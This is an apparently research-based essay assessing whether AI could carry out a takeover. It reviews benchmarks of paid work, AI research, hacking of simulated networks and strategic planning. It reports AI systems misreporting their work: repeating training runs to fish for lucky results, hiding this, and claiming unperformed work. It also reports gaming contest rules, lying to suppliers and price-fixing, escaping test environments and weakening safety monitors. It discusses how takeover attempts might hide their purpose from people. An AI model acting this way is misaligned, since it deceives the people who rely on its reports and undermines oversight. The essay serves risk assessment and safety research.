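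If many copies of an AI attempted a takeover, they could try to be more reliable by doing the same work and comparing their answers. This removes random mistakes but not those that every copy makes. Averaged across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. Trying again hardly helped GPT-6.2 Astra, which answered 97.8% of questions correctly on one try and 97.9% correctly at least once in four tries. In one family of questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, so even models from rival companies can share a weakness.

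The weaknesses this exam found would matter for an AI working in a warehouse, but less for one searching for flaws in software. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on the strict measure for mathematical and symbolic questions. To find out whether AI is reliable enough for a takeover, researchers would need to repeat this kind of test with tasks that take many steps.

### Why some skills come first

In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner discussed why AI might stay uneven, starting with the fact that some work is easier to check than other work. Reinforcement learning depends on a quick and reliable way to recognise a good result. A computer can run a program or check the answer to a mathematics problem millions of times, but it can't test a business strategy that way. Toner's other examples, such as planning an event or arranging a child's summer around several camps,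 don't require much intellect but are also difficult to score.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Recent tests by METR support this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress on skills used in AI research. But METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the tests useful, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

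Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, gives an example of poor judgement in a very capable model. He asked Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it enjoyable. The model did work that he thinks would have taken people months, and he found no major errors. But its first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and its second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes once he complained, but it hadn't noticed any of them itself. Users can make such corrections in ordinary work, but AI systems planning a takeover would have to do without them, or get them from people who didn't know what they were helping with.

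How well AI does a job also depends on how much of the relevant information it can get. Software is almost ideal, because a programmer can give a model a whole program as text. Toner contrasts this with the work of a colleague who manages a research centre's money at Georgetown University. That job involves several awkward computer systems, partly outdated guidance, and knowing whom to ask for an exception. Much of an experienced laboratory scientist's knowledge is also tacit, and comes from decades of handling equipment. Of the three jobs, hacking and AI research have a large public record of code and papers. Strategy has histories and memoirs, but these omit much of what leaders kept secret or never put into words.

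A third cause is memory. In *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing, late 2025), Mollick points out that language models do not permanently learn from the new tasks they do. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) breaks human intelligence into ten broad abilities and scores AI on each. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses the same framework. In it, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on every measure of storing new long-term memories, although GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4 at some other things. Both models are now old. An AI agent can also keep notes in files and read them later, which is enough for many jobs. Notes may be less adequate when an agent has to learn how a rival tends to react over months of dealing with it.

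Toner adds that AI does worse when someone is trying to make it fail. A scientist using AI for research has no opponent, but a customer service system has to cope with customers who try to trick it, and a military system faces an enemy that wants it to fail. People can still manipulate AI agents by hiding instructions in the material the agents read. An AI that did well in cooperative workplaces might therefore do much worse in a takeover attempt, because its opponents could use these tricks.

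### How a missing skill could stop a takeover

Because of these gaps, an AI that does most work might be unable to complete a long plan. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) uses a model from economics in which the chance of completing a sequence of tasks is the product of the chances of completing each one. In this model, an uneven AI does worse on long plans than its average success rate suggests. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and an AI has a 99% chance of succeeding at 19 of them but a 10% chance at the other. The plan works 8% of the time. If the AI's chance at every step equaled its average, about 95%, the plan would work 33% of the time.

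Ordinary work has similar bottlenecks. One Useful Thing describes a team that used GPT-4.1 to update 12 major reviews of medical research in two days, which would normally take about 12 years of human labour. The system screened over 146,000 citations and was more accurate than human reviewers. But it could not email researchers to ask for unpublished data, so a person still had to handle a few cases.

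People can also do the steps that an AI is bad at. In Coey's model, the organiser can give each task to the human or the AI, whichever is better at it. If the AI in the 20-step plan hired a person with a 90% chance of completing the weak step, the whole plan would succeed 74% of the time. A takeover would be harder to organise this way, because the AI would have to hide the purpose of the work. It could more easily get help with renting a building than with deciding when to attack.

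Another problem with relying on gaps is that an AI that can do most jobs can't have a serious weakness that most jobs would expose. If it couldn't remember what happened last week or tell when its own work was poor, employers would still need people in a large part of the economy. Morris and colleagues suggest that highly jagged AI will tend to work alongside people, who keep an advantage where the AI is weak, while smoother AI may have little effect on jobs until it suddenly becomes cheaper than people at nearly everything. If they are right, broad automation of jobs would be a sign that AI had become fairly smooth. Its remaining weaknesses would have to be in skills that few jobs test, such as beating determined opponents or pursuing a secret plan for years.

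Morris and colleagues also think that AI with more even abilities may pose a greater risk of loss of control. An AI with extreme strengths and weaknesses may need people's help to complete complicated plans across several fields, which gives them more chances to notice what it is doing. An AI with more even abilities would need less help. Morris and colleagues offer this as an argument and call for research to test it. They add that uneven AI could also cause harm in other ways, since a system with superhuman skill in one field and no common sense could cause accidents or help criminals.

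A falling jaggedness index could therefore be a warning, but only if average performance is high or rising, because an AI that was equally bad at everything would be no threat. Gemini 3 Pro had a higher average and a lower index than its predecessor on two tasks. The same change across a wide range of tasks, including strategy, would be much more worrying.

### How early peaks could bring danger sooner

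Unevenness might also make AI dangerous before it can do most work. We expect AI to become exceptionally good at programming first, because programming is easy to check and has abundant data. Hacking and AI research both rely on programming. Morris and colleagues warn that an unexpected jump in AI's ability to find software flaws could threaten power grids or banks before defences were ready. A government that watched only for mass unemployment would miss this danger.

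AI's skill at programming could also help to remove its weaknesses elsewhere. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the labour of building and running experiments holds back much AI research. AI that took over this labour could speed up research even if people still had to supply the ideas. Some of the people Toner argues with expect AI eventually to automate the research needed to fix its remaining weaknesses. Those weaknesses might then disappear in quick succession, with AI becoming capable at nursing and strategy at about the same time.

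But an early peak would not by itself give AI the ability to take over. Morris and colleagues think a system probably needs some minimum level of memory and planning ability before even great strength in other areas would much affect society. A group of people could do the planning and use the AI for hacking, but that would not be a takeover by AI.

Early peaks in AI's abilities would make the takeover argument less useful as a warning, but would not refute it. Toner thinks the order in which capabilities arrive deserves more attention, and urges people who want AI to help defend against cyberattacks or diseases to work on those uses now. Otherwise, AI might become good at attacking long before it is good at defending.

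### Whether the gaps will last

AI could stay uneven and still outperform humans at everything. One Useful Thing discusses a picture by the writer Tomas Pueyo in which AI's abilities keep their jagged outline but grow until even the weakest is beyond human level. On the index, an AI three standard deviations better than the average person at hacking and one standard deviation better at strategy would have a J of 1, which is more jagged than Gemini 3 Pro in the earlier example, even though it beats the average person at both. Only weaknesses that stay below professional level count against the generality premise.

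Michael Dickens's post *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (Philosophical Multicore, 2026) argues that such weaknesses tend to disappear quickly. In 2021 AI could not do arithmetic reliably and could write only short pieces of code, which people had to check. It began to write code on its own in 2025, and by August 2026 it was settling mathematical questions that had been open for a century. Most of what the best systems do well is work AI was useless at five years earlier. Dickens thinks anyone extrapolating from this record should expect AI to learn what it is now bad at, though he doesn't claim to know in what order.

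A more recent case fits this pattern. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that in six months the best models had gone from struggling with Slay the Spire, a hard strategy video game, to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

A computer can check results in arithmetic, code, mathematics and video games. AI's progress in these areas is good evidence that it will close its remaining gaps in hacking and the engineering side of AI research, but weaker evidence about political strategy, where nobody can run a million trials and see who wins. AI has also improved at skills that a computer can't easily check. Coey notes that AI has caught up with people, or nearly caught up, at using language and understanding what others are thinking, which evolution also trained humans to do. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business and got a plan that would have impressed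 him from a team of MBA students, though he didn't go on to test whether the model could run the business.

Gaps may also close in sudden jumps. When one weakness holds back many uses of AI, developers have a strong reason to focus on it. In late 2025, for example, a much better image generator from Google quickly made AI good at producing slides, because the models could already do the research and writing. If memory is now the main obstacle, solving it could improve AI at both ordinary office jobs and long-term planning. The generality premise would then hold because the same obstacle had held back both, rather than because both rely on a single underlying ability. Mollick expects little warning before such jumps, but he thinks each one so far has left new places where people are needed.

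Toner objects to reasoning that follows a trend to its end and ignores what happens on the way, because a few years in which AI was superb at some things and poor at others could change who holds power. She does not claim that any of these gaps is permanent. Coey thinks the gap between AI's best and worst performance is still growing, though he gives no measurements. If he is right, AI's average ability will be far beyond human level by the time it stops making mistakes that no person would make, so waiting for those mistakes to stop before taking the risk of a takeover seriously would mean waiting too long.

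## Tests of AI on ordinary paid work

Step 1 of the argument is that AI can do most economically valuable work. Two benchmarks come closest to testing this, because both compare AI's work with what a professional produced for the same assignment. The best model had matched or beaten professionals on 74% of GDPval tasks by February 2026, but the best score on the Remote Labor Index was still only 15.8% in July.

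### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is a set of 240 freelance projects, such as animating an advertisement, drawing a floor plan or analysing data. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought most of them from experienced freelancers on the website Upwork. Each project includes the client's brief, the files needed for the work and the finished work the professional delivered. On average, a project took a person 29 hours and cost $633. The median time was 11.5 hours and the median cost was $200.

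An AI agent gets the brief and the files, and three evaluators compare its work with the professional's. A project counts as automated if most of them think that the AI's version is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues found detailed checklists inadequate, because a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, automated 2.5% of projects. Some agents handed in corrupted files, or eight-second videos when the client wanted eight minutes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports much higher scores since then.

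| Model | Projects automated |
|---|---|
| Manus (best in October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Part of the rise in scores comes from giving agents more time, better tools and more money. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had an hour for each project and lacked much of the software they needed. Agents now get up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticises their work. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives an original spending limit of $30 per project, while Fable 5 could spend $150, not far below what the median client paid a person. The newer scores are still the better guide to takeover capability, because AI systems attempting a takeover would presumably use good tools too.

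AI's work can also look better than it is. One project required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a good-looking picture with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge instead of people, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as human evaluators did.

### Tasks from 44 occupations

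OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to cover more of the economy. It draws on the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP and, within each, the mostly digital occupations whose workers earn the most in total. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks resembling their own work. The tasks take a person about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a quote for a customer. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm writes a report on an insurance claim.

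Other experts from the same occupation compare the AI's work with the professional's, without knowing which is which, and say which is better or whether they are equally good. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of comparisons and tied another 14%, for a total of 74%. Later models have also attempted the tasks, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. But Artificial Analysis compares models with one another rather than with people, so its results don't show how often the later models match or beat professionals.

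When experts reviewed the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a professional, they most often judged its work acceptable but worse. They rated about 29% of the work they reviewed bad or catastrophic, including 3% that could have done serious harm, for example by giving a wrong diagnosis.

Someone still has to find those mistakes. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how long a task takes if an expert tries the model first, checks the result and redoes the work when it isn't good enough:

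expected time = M + R + (1 − w)·H

GPT-5 took under 5 minutes per task, and reviewing its work took an expert 109 minutes. The expert would have taken 404 minutes working alone, and the model's work was better on 39% of tasks. If the expert reviews every output and redoes the task whenever the model's work isn't better, the expected time is about 360 minutes, which is only 12% faster than working alone. Even if the model's work were always better, the expert would be only about 3.6 times as fast, because they would still have to review it.

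### Why the scores are so far apart

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, although the two tests used different settings of the model. Brand and Burnham compare both tests with a third, APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
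| Usual result | Documents and spreadsheets | Written answers | Images, video, audio and 3D models |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Task length alone doesn't explain why AI scores differ across GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index. GDPval scores fall as tasks get longer, and Anthropic found the same pattern in people's everyday use of Claude. But APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three, and models scored far lower on it than on GDPval. On the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. AI can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but it can't yet reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

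The nature of the tasks seems to matter more. Projects in the Remote Labor Index had to be easy to judge by looking or listening, so many involve design, video or 3D models, and AI is weaker at these than at text. Each project also has many parts, and a client may reject the whole project because of one flawed part. GDPval gives the model short, complete instructions and only the files it needs. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant files from other projects and uses tasks that were revised to be harder for models.

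The Remote Labor Index therefore probably understates AI's ability at office work. An AI's failure to make a 3D model of an engagement ring is also weak evidence about its ability to hack or plan. GDPval's tasks, however, are tidier than real office work.

Scores on other tests have risen since the summer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, compared with 17.4% for Fable 5. On BenchCAD, which tests computer-aided design, GPT-6 Astra scored 95.9%, up from 83.3% for OpenAI's previous model. The Remote Labor Index includes a lot of this kind of design work, so the best current models would probably automate more than 15.8% of its projects.

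### Doing tasks and doing a job

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a less formal test, in which a staff member gave AI three tasks that people at Epoch had already done. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each and asked whether he would use the result.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Even chance of success by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website for a complex economic model | It worked, but many of its predictions were wrong | Late 2027 |
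| Write an article from survey data, with two rounds of comments | Readable, but with so many small errors that he preferred to start again | Around the end of 2028 |
| Move a finished article to two websites | The main text arrived on one site, with invented footnotes | Mid-2028 |

AI did worst at the third task, tedious work that takes a person about two hours. The models he used are now old. GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, so his forecast for this task may prove too cautious.

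Even if AI succeeded at all three, he wouldn't expect to lose his job at once, because other parts of the job would become the hard part. For example, Epoch's staff prepare questions before recording a podcast. If AI wrote better questions, someone would still have to ask good follow-ups during the conversation. He thinks people who define a job as "just doing Y" and then forecast when AI will do Y will usually predict automation too early.

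The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* distinguishes completing tasks from pursuing goals. For example, a lawyer may be about to settle a dispute between siblings over a trust when the client suddenly decides to go to court. The lawyer then has to change the whole plan while still serving the client and the firm. The models tested on APEX-Agents often failed at something much simpler, which was keeping track of the task as their own work changed the files they were using.

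Anthropic tested this more directly by letting Claude run an office vending machine. Employees persuaded Claude to stock tungsten cubes and to give discounts to anyone who claimed to have a code. The business lost money for months and began to make a profit only after Anthropic added a second AI as chief executive to keep the first focused on making money.

Vague instructions cause similar trouble. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the relevant data, GPT-5 did worse. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra handles vague instructions better, asks questions when the answer could change the result, and adapts to new requirements without dropping the original goal. Repeating the GDPval experiment with current models would be a good way to check whether they handle vague instructions better.

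The distinction between tasks and jobs affects what step 1 would show. An AI that could do most tasks, but needed people to set its goals and notice when they had changed, would be poorly equipped to run a takeover. To do most *jobs*, an AI would have to keep pursuing a goal as circumstances changed, which is also a large part of strategy. Step 1 is therefore harder to meet if it is read as a claim about jobs, but it then gives the generality premise more support.

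### Desk work and physical work

Language models have the most scope in office jobs. Anthropic estimates that they could in theory perform 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations and 90% in office and administrative ones. Its estimates for other groups include 91% for management, 89% for law, 60% for healthcare practitioners and 50.5% for social services (Euronews, 2026). These are not test results, and the figure for management does not mean that AI can run a company. Generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, but adoption does not measure how well AI does people's jobs.

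Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings. Driving and warehouse work are among the most exposed jobs. Robots can do little of the work of nurses or general repairers, even in a tightly controlled environment. Robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks, and if prices keep falling at the past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Better AI could change this forecast by making each robot more useful.

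General-purpose models are also learning to operate robots. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not connect to a robot dog without help. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that by the following June, Opus 4.7 working alone was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at the tasks people had completed, though none of those people were robotics experts. Results are worse when a model has to understand a home or an office. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), Claude models controlled a simulated robot in situations designed to expose failures, and the small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs.

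The physical tasks that robots can do take up 34% of American working hours. If those tasks are three-quarters of all physical work, then physical work takes up about 45% of working hours, so people could do at most 55% remotely. The true share is lower because some non-physical work, such as looking after a class of children, has to be done in person.

Step 1 is therefore much better evidence of takeover capability if AI gets there through desk work than if robots do much of the work. Suppose "most work" means more than half of all working hours. An AI without robots would have to do about 91% of non-physical work to reach that level. In the earlier toy model, it would then have about a 75% chance of being able to do AI research, hacking and strategy, provided that these are typical desk jobs. If robots already did their 34% of hours, AI would need to do only 29% of non-physical work, and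 the chance would fall to about 2%.

### How much of the economy the tests cover

Workers in the occupations GDPval covers earn about $3 trillion a year, a little over a quarter of all American wages by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures. Even a perfect score would not show that AI could do most economically valuable work, because most of that work is in other occupations. GDPval also includes only 30 tasks for each occupation. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of freelance work.

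The results support a weaker claim, that AI can match professionals on most well-specified tasks in the desk jobs GDPval covers. That is far from broad labor automation, although the highest score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in less than a year.

Both tests leave out work that depends on other people. GDPval has no tasks that require communication between colleagues or a great deal of unwritten knowledge. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, managing a project team and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. A takeover might require an AI to win people's trust and keep a group working together for a year, but an AI could get full marks on both tests without doing either.

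## Tests of AI on research, hacking and strategic planning

AI is better at hacking than at AI research or strategic planning. By December 2026 the strongest models could take over a hardened simulated company network without help. In AI research, they do much of the engineering well but are poor at choosing ideas and at noticing when a project has gone wrong. Researchers have tested strategic planning least, mostly with games and simulations that have no human opponents.

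### AI research inside the companies

AI research consists of many kinds of work, so AI could master some parts of it years before others. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides this work into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one, on a scale from 0 to 5.

OpenAI's researchers give tasks to coding agents, and the company estimates how many the agents finish without human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) groups the tasks by how long they would take a person.

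| Time for a person | Finished unaided in March | Finished unaided in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. From August to mid-October, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Writing that code is engineering, so AI has not mastered even the engineering side of the job.

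OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If they have learned to delegate what agents are good at, the success rate could rise without any improvement in the models. If they now trust agents with harder work, the figures understate the progress. The figures also exclude tasks that nobody would give to an agent, so a 46% success rate doesn't mean that agents can do 46% of AI research.

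The researchers value the agents highly. When asked hypothetically what they would give up to keep the agents, the median researcher said 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power.

METR studied the effect of such help at Anthropic, where its staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. If that estimate is right, the pace without AI would have been roughly 1.2 times the earlier one.

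These numbers are uncertain. The pace was 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

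Both companies' figures describe AI working for people who choose the projects and judge the results. AI systems secretly trying to become more capable would have to do both themselves.

### Finding something new

Epoch AI tested whether AI could do a whole research project, starting with the idea. It gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on specialised AI chips, without internet access. It asked them to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one for post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for either model to have seen it.

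*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment. But the method slowed training, and when Epoch compared the methods after similar amounts of training time, the figure fell to 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky run would make a useless method look good. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. An employer would have to check all such work, and so would other AI copies relying on it for a takeover, unless the copies were more honest with one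 another than with people.

The test sets a high bar because it compares AI with SDPO, a successful piece of human research. Most research ideas fail, and a typical professional with the same 3,000 hours might not have matched SDPO either. Step 3 of the takeover argument requires only professional skill, so it would help to know how ordinary AI researchers would score.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, instead gave an AI agent the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it was built for. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing to answer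 each question and write a paper. The original authors then graded its work as if reviewing for the conference.

The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. One reviewer called the experiments "bizarre". The other objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work.

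The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. This surprised the researchers' collaborators. Nine of the 11 who made a prediction before the experiment expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

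The agents' early ideas were also reasonable and resembled the human authors' initial ideas, but the agents dropped them too soon. In the personas project, the agent planned up to 48 hours of exploration across three methods, saw some promising results from the first, and stopped exploring after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, even though their own reviews recommended rejection. When a review criticised the basis of the work, they added caveats rather than starting again.

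Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for a particular position on self-improving AI, which could have affected the study's design. But the grades were not close to acceptance, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way when the team repeated one of the projects with it.

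A larger test in other sciences had similar results. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked scientists, most of them from American national laboratories, to propose 15 follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. The scientists listed what a good follow-up would have to establish. Nine AI agents each wrote a paper on every proposal, and none of the 135 papers established everything on the scientists' list. In 114 of them, the agent had broken a rule of honest research, most often by claiming work it had not done or reporting numbers that contradicted its own records.

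GPT-6 Astra passed the honesty check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. Every other agent failed on all 15. GPT-6 Astra also judged the papers, so its lead may partly reflect leniency towards its own work. The standard was strict, as a paper failed if it missed a single condition. The agents had no time limit and could return to their work up to five times, but they still tended to check it too leniently and to answer a narrower question than the one they had been asked.

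### Engineering and judgement

AI does much better on research tasks that come with a score. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image-recognition program as fast as possible. Fable cut the best known time from 1.98 seconds to 1.83, while two slightly older models could not beat 1.98. But people had to regrade Fable's entry because some of its changes exploited the rules.

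OpenAI has also used AI for a much larger piece of engineering. Given a brief prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the settings and chips for post-training a smaller model, Luna, and ran the training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from early 2026, offers an explanation. If an AI can write good tests for a program, it can keep changing the program until the tests pass. It may make many bad decisions, but the tests expose them and it can try again. The post describes two large software projects on which this approach produced what looked like the equivalent of three to 12 months of useful human work each.

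The same setup did much worse on an AI research problem that involved improving something already well optimised. It made between a few days' and slightly over a week's worth of progress. It was weakest at finding good ideas, deciding which to pursue and dividing its time among them. The author calls this kind of skill "taste" and thinks it is improving considerably more slowly than AI's general ability to act on its own.

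A reliable way to judge research would help developers train this skill. Kirgis and colleagues found that AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human experts, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents then treated all the criticisms as about equally important. The test also could not show whether the reviewers recognised good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

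The distinction between engineering and judgement is useful, but the two overlap. Carrying out someone else's idea also takes judgement, for instance to tell whether an experiment failed because the idea is wrong or because the code has a bug. Newer models in Epoch's test had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method, without disclosing this, and Fable 5.1 tried to build it but gave up after several bad results. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these models matched the original, which suggests that AI lacks more than ideas.

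How much this matters depends on what professional AI research requires. Redwood's author believes much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting work, so very fast engineers with mediocre taste could speed it up a great deal. Kapoor and Narayanan expect faster progress on narrow goals such as efficiency, but doubt that improving scores on checkable tasks will lead to much broader advances. Many people at AI companies mostly build and run other people's experiments. AI is close to their level on much of that work, but it is not close to replacing the people who decide what the experiments should be.

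### Hacking

The most demanding published test of hacking comes from AISI, which builds simulated company networks and measures whether a model can take control of them. In December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models had compromised the Zero Energy network without human help in every run they completed. The network was hardened, and AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. Both models had to do original security research to succeed.

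Progress was very fast. No model had beaten AISI's small, weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did in April. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never beat the hardest network, but GPT-6 Astra, launched in September, beat it in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, which would buy about three hours of a person's time at the average pay for American computer and mathematical occupations.

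Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack:

- *No active defenders.* Nobody was watching the network or trying to remove the intruder. A security team might have noticed the attack early, disconnected machines or changed passwords.
- *Extra starting access.* A mistake in the setup gave the models more access at the beginning than AISI had intended. The result therefore doesn't show that they could have broken in from the planned starting point.
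- *Safeguards off.* AISI removed the protections that normally stop a model from helping with attacks.

The missing defenders matter most to the takeover argument, because an AI trying to seize power would have to keep control of many networks for weeks or months while their owners looked for it, perhaps using AI of their own. The safeguards matter less, because developers design them mainly to stop customers from misusing a model, and they may not restrain copies running inside the company. They may not stop outsiders for long either. If the best downloadable models stay six to seven months behind at hacking, as Epoch AI found in October, anyone could download a model that hacks as well as GPT-6 Astra by about April 2027 and remove its safeguards.

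Some evidence comes from real systems. In November California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which, according to the state's attorney general, its agents escaped from testing environments. OpenAI reported in October, as EconoTimes also notes, that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. A takeover would require weakening a company's monitoring, among other things. But people discovered these incidents, and a hidden takeover attempt would have to go undetected.

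AISI's result leaves little doubt that AI can do a large part of a professional hacker's job. Redwood's author, who had tested an earlier model on fairly well-protected targets, thinks AI is good at this work partly because it knows so many specialised facts about computer systems. A model has read about nearly every kind of system, whereas a human expert may know only one kind very well. The obvious next test is to add defenders who can respond, and measure how long the AI stays in the network as well as whether it gets in.

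### Strategic planning

A good test of strategy would have opponents who adapt, allies who might defect, and enough time for early mistakes to matter. The tests so far have some of these features but not all.

The video game Slay the Spire, at which AI has improved quickly, is the most limited test. The player builds a deck of cards to fight a series of monsters, which takes planning because a card that helps now may be a burden later. But the monsters follow fixed rules and don't learn to anticipate the player. A player who loses can also start again, which a failed conspirator usually can't do.

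Running a business is a closer test of strategic planning. Andon Labs, which worked with Anthropic on an office vending machine, also built a simulation called Vending-Bench 2. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, finding suppliers, negotiating prices and handling complaints. Some suppliers overcharge or try to cheat it. Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 in late 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good player could earn about $63,000.

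Opus 4.6 got this result partly by being dishonest. It lied to suppliers and failed to pay refunds it had promised customers. In a version with competing vending machines, it organised a price-fixing agreement. An AI planning a takeover would need to deceive people and form alliances in similar ways, and later models are probably better at both. But the suppliers were simulated, and they wanted a good deal, not to stop the model at any cost.

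In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private and then move at the same time, so each has to judge who will keep a promise. In 2022 Meta's AI system Cicero played 40 games against people in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

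A later paper, *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024), found that Cicero succeeded more through its moves than its messages and had trouble deceiving and persuading people. Cicero was also built for this one game and trained on records of human play. Like a program that plays Go, it shows that AI can learn a strategic task, but it is weak evidence that an AI trained on office work would learn to do the same. The games were also fast, lasting a few hours, so players had little time to investigate a rival they distrusted.

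Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three general-purpose models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). The models announced intentions they did not plan to follow, though nobody had told them to deceive, and they reasoned about what the other side believed. A strategist needs both abilities. However, the models played only against one another, so the results don't show whether they would beat experienced people. A model that writes fluently about deterrence may also still make poor decisions.

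Forecasting tournaments provide the clearest comparison with human experts. Forecasters give a probability p for each event, and the Brier score measures how wrong they were:

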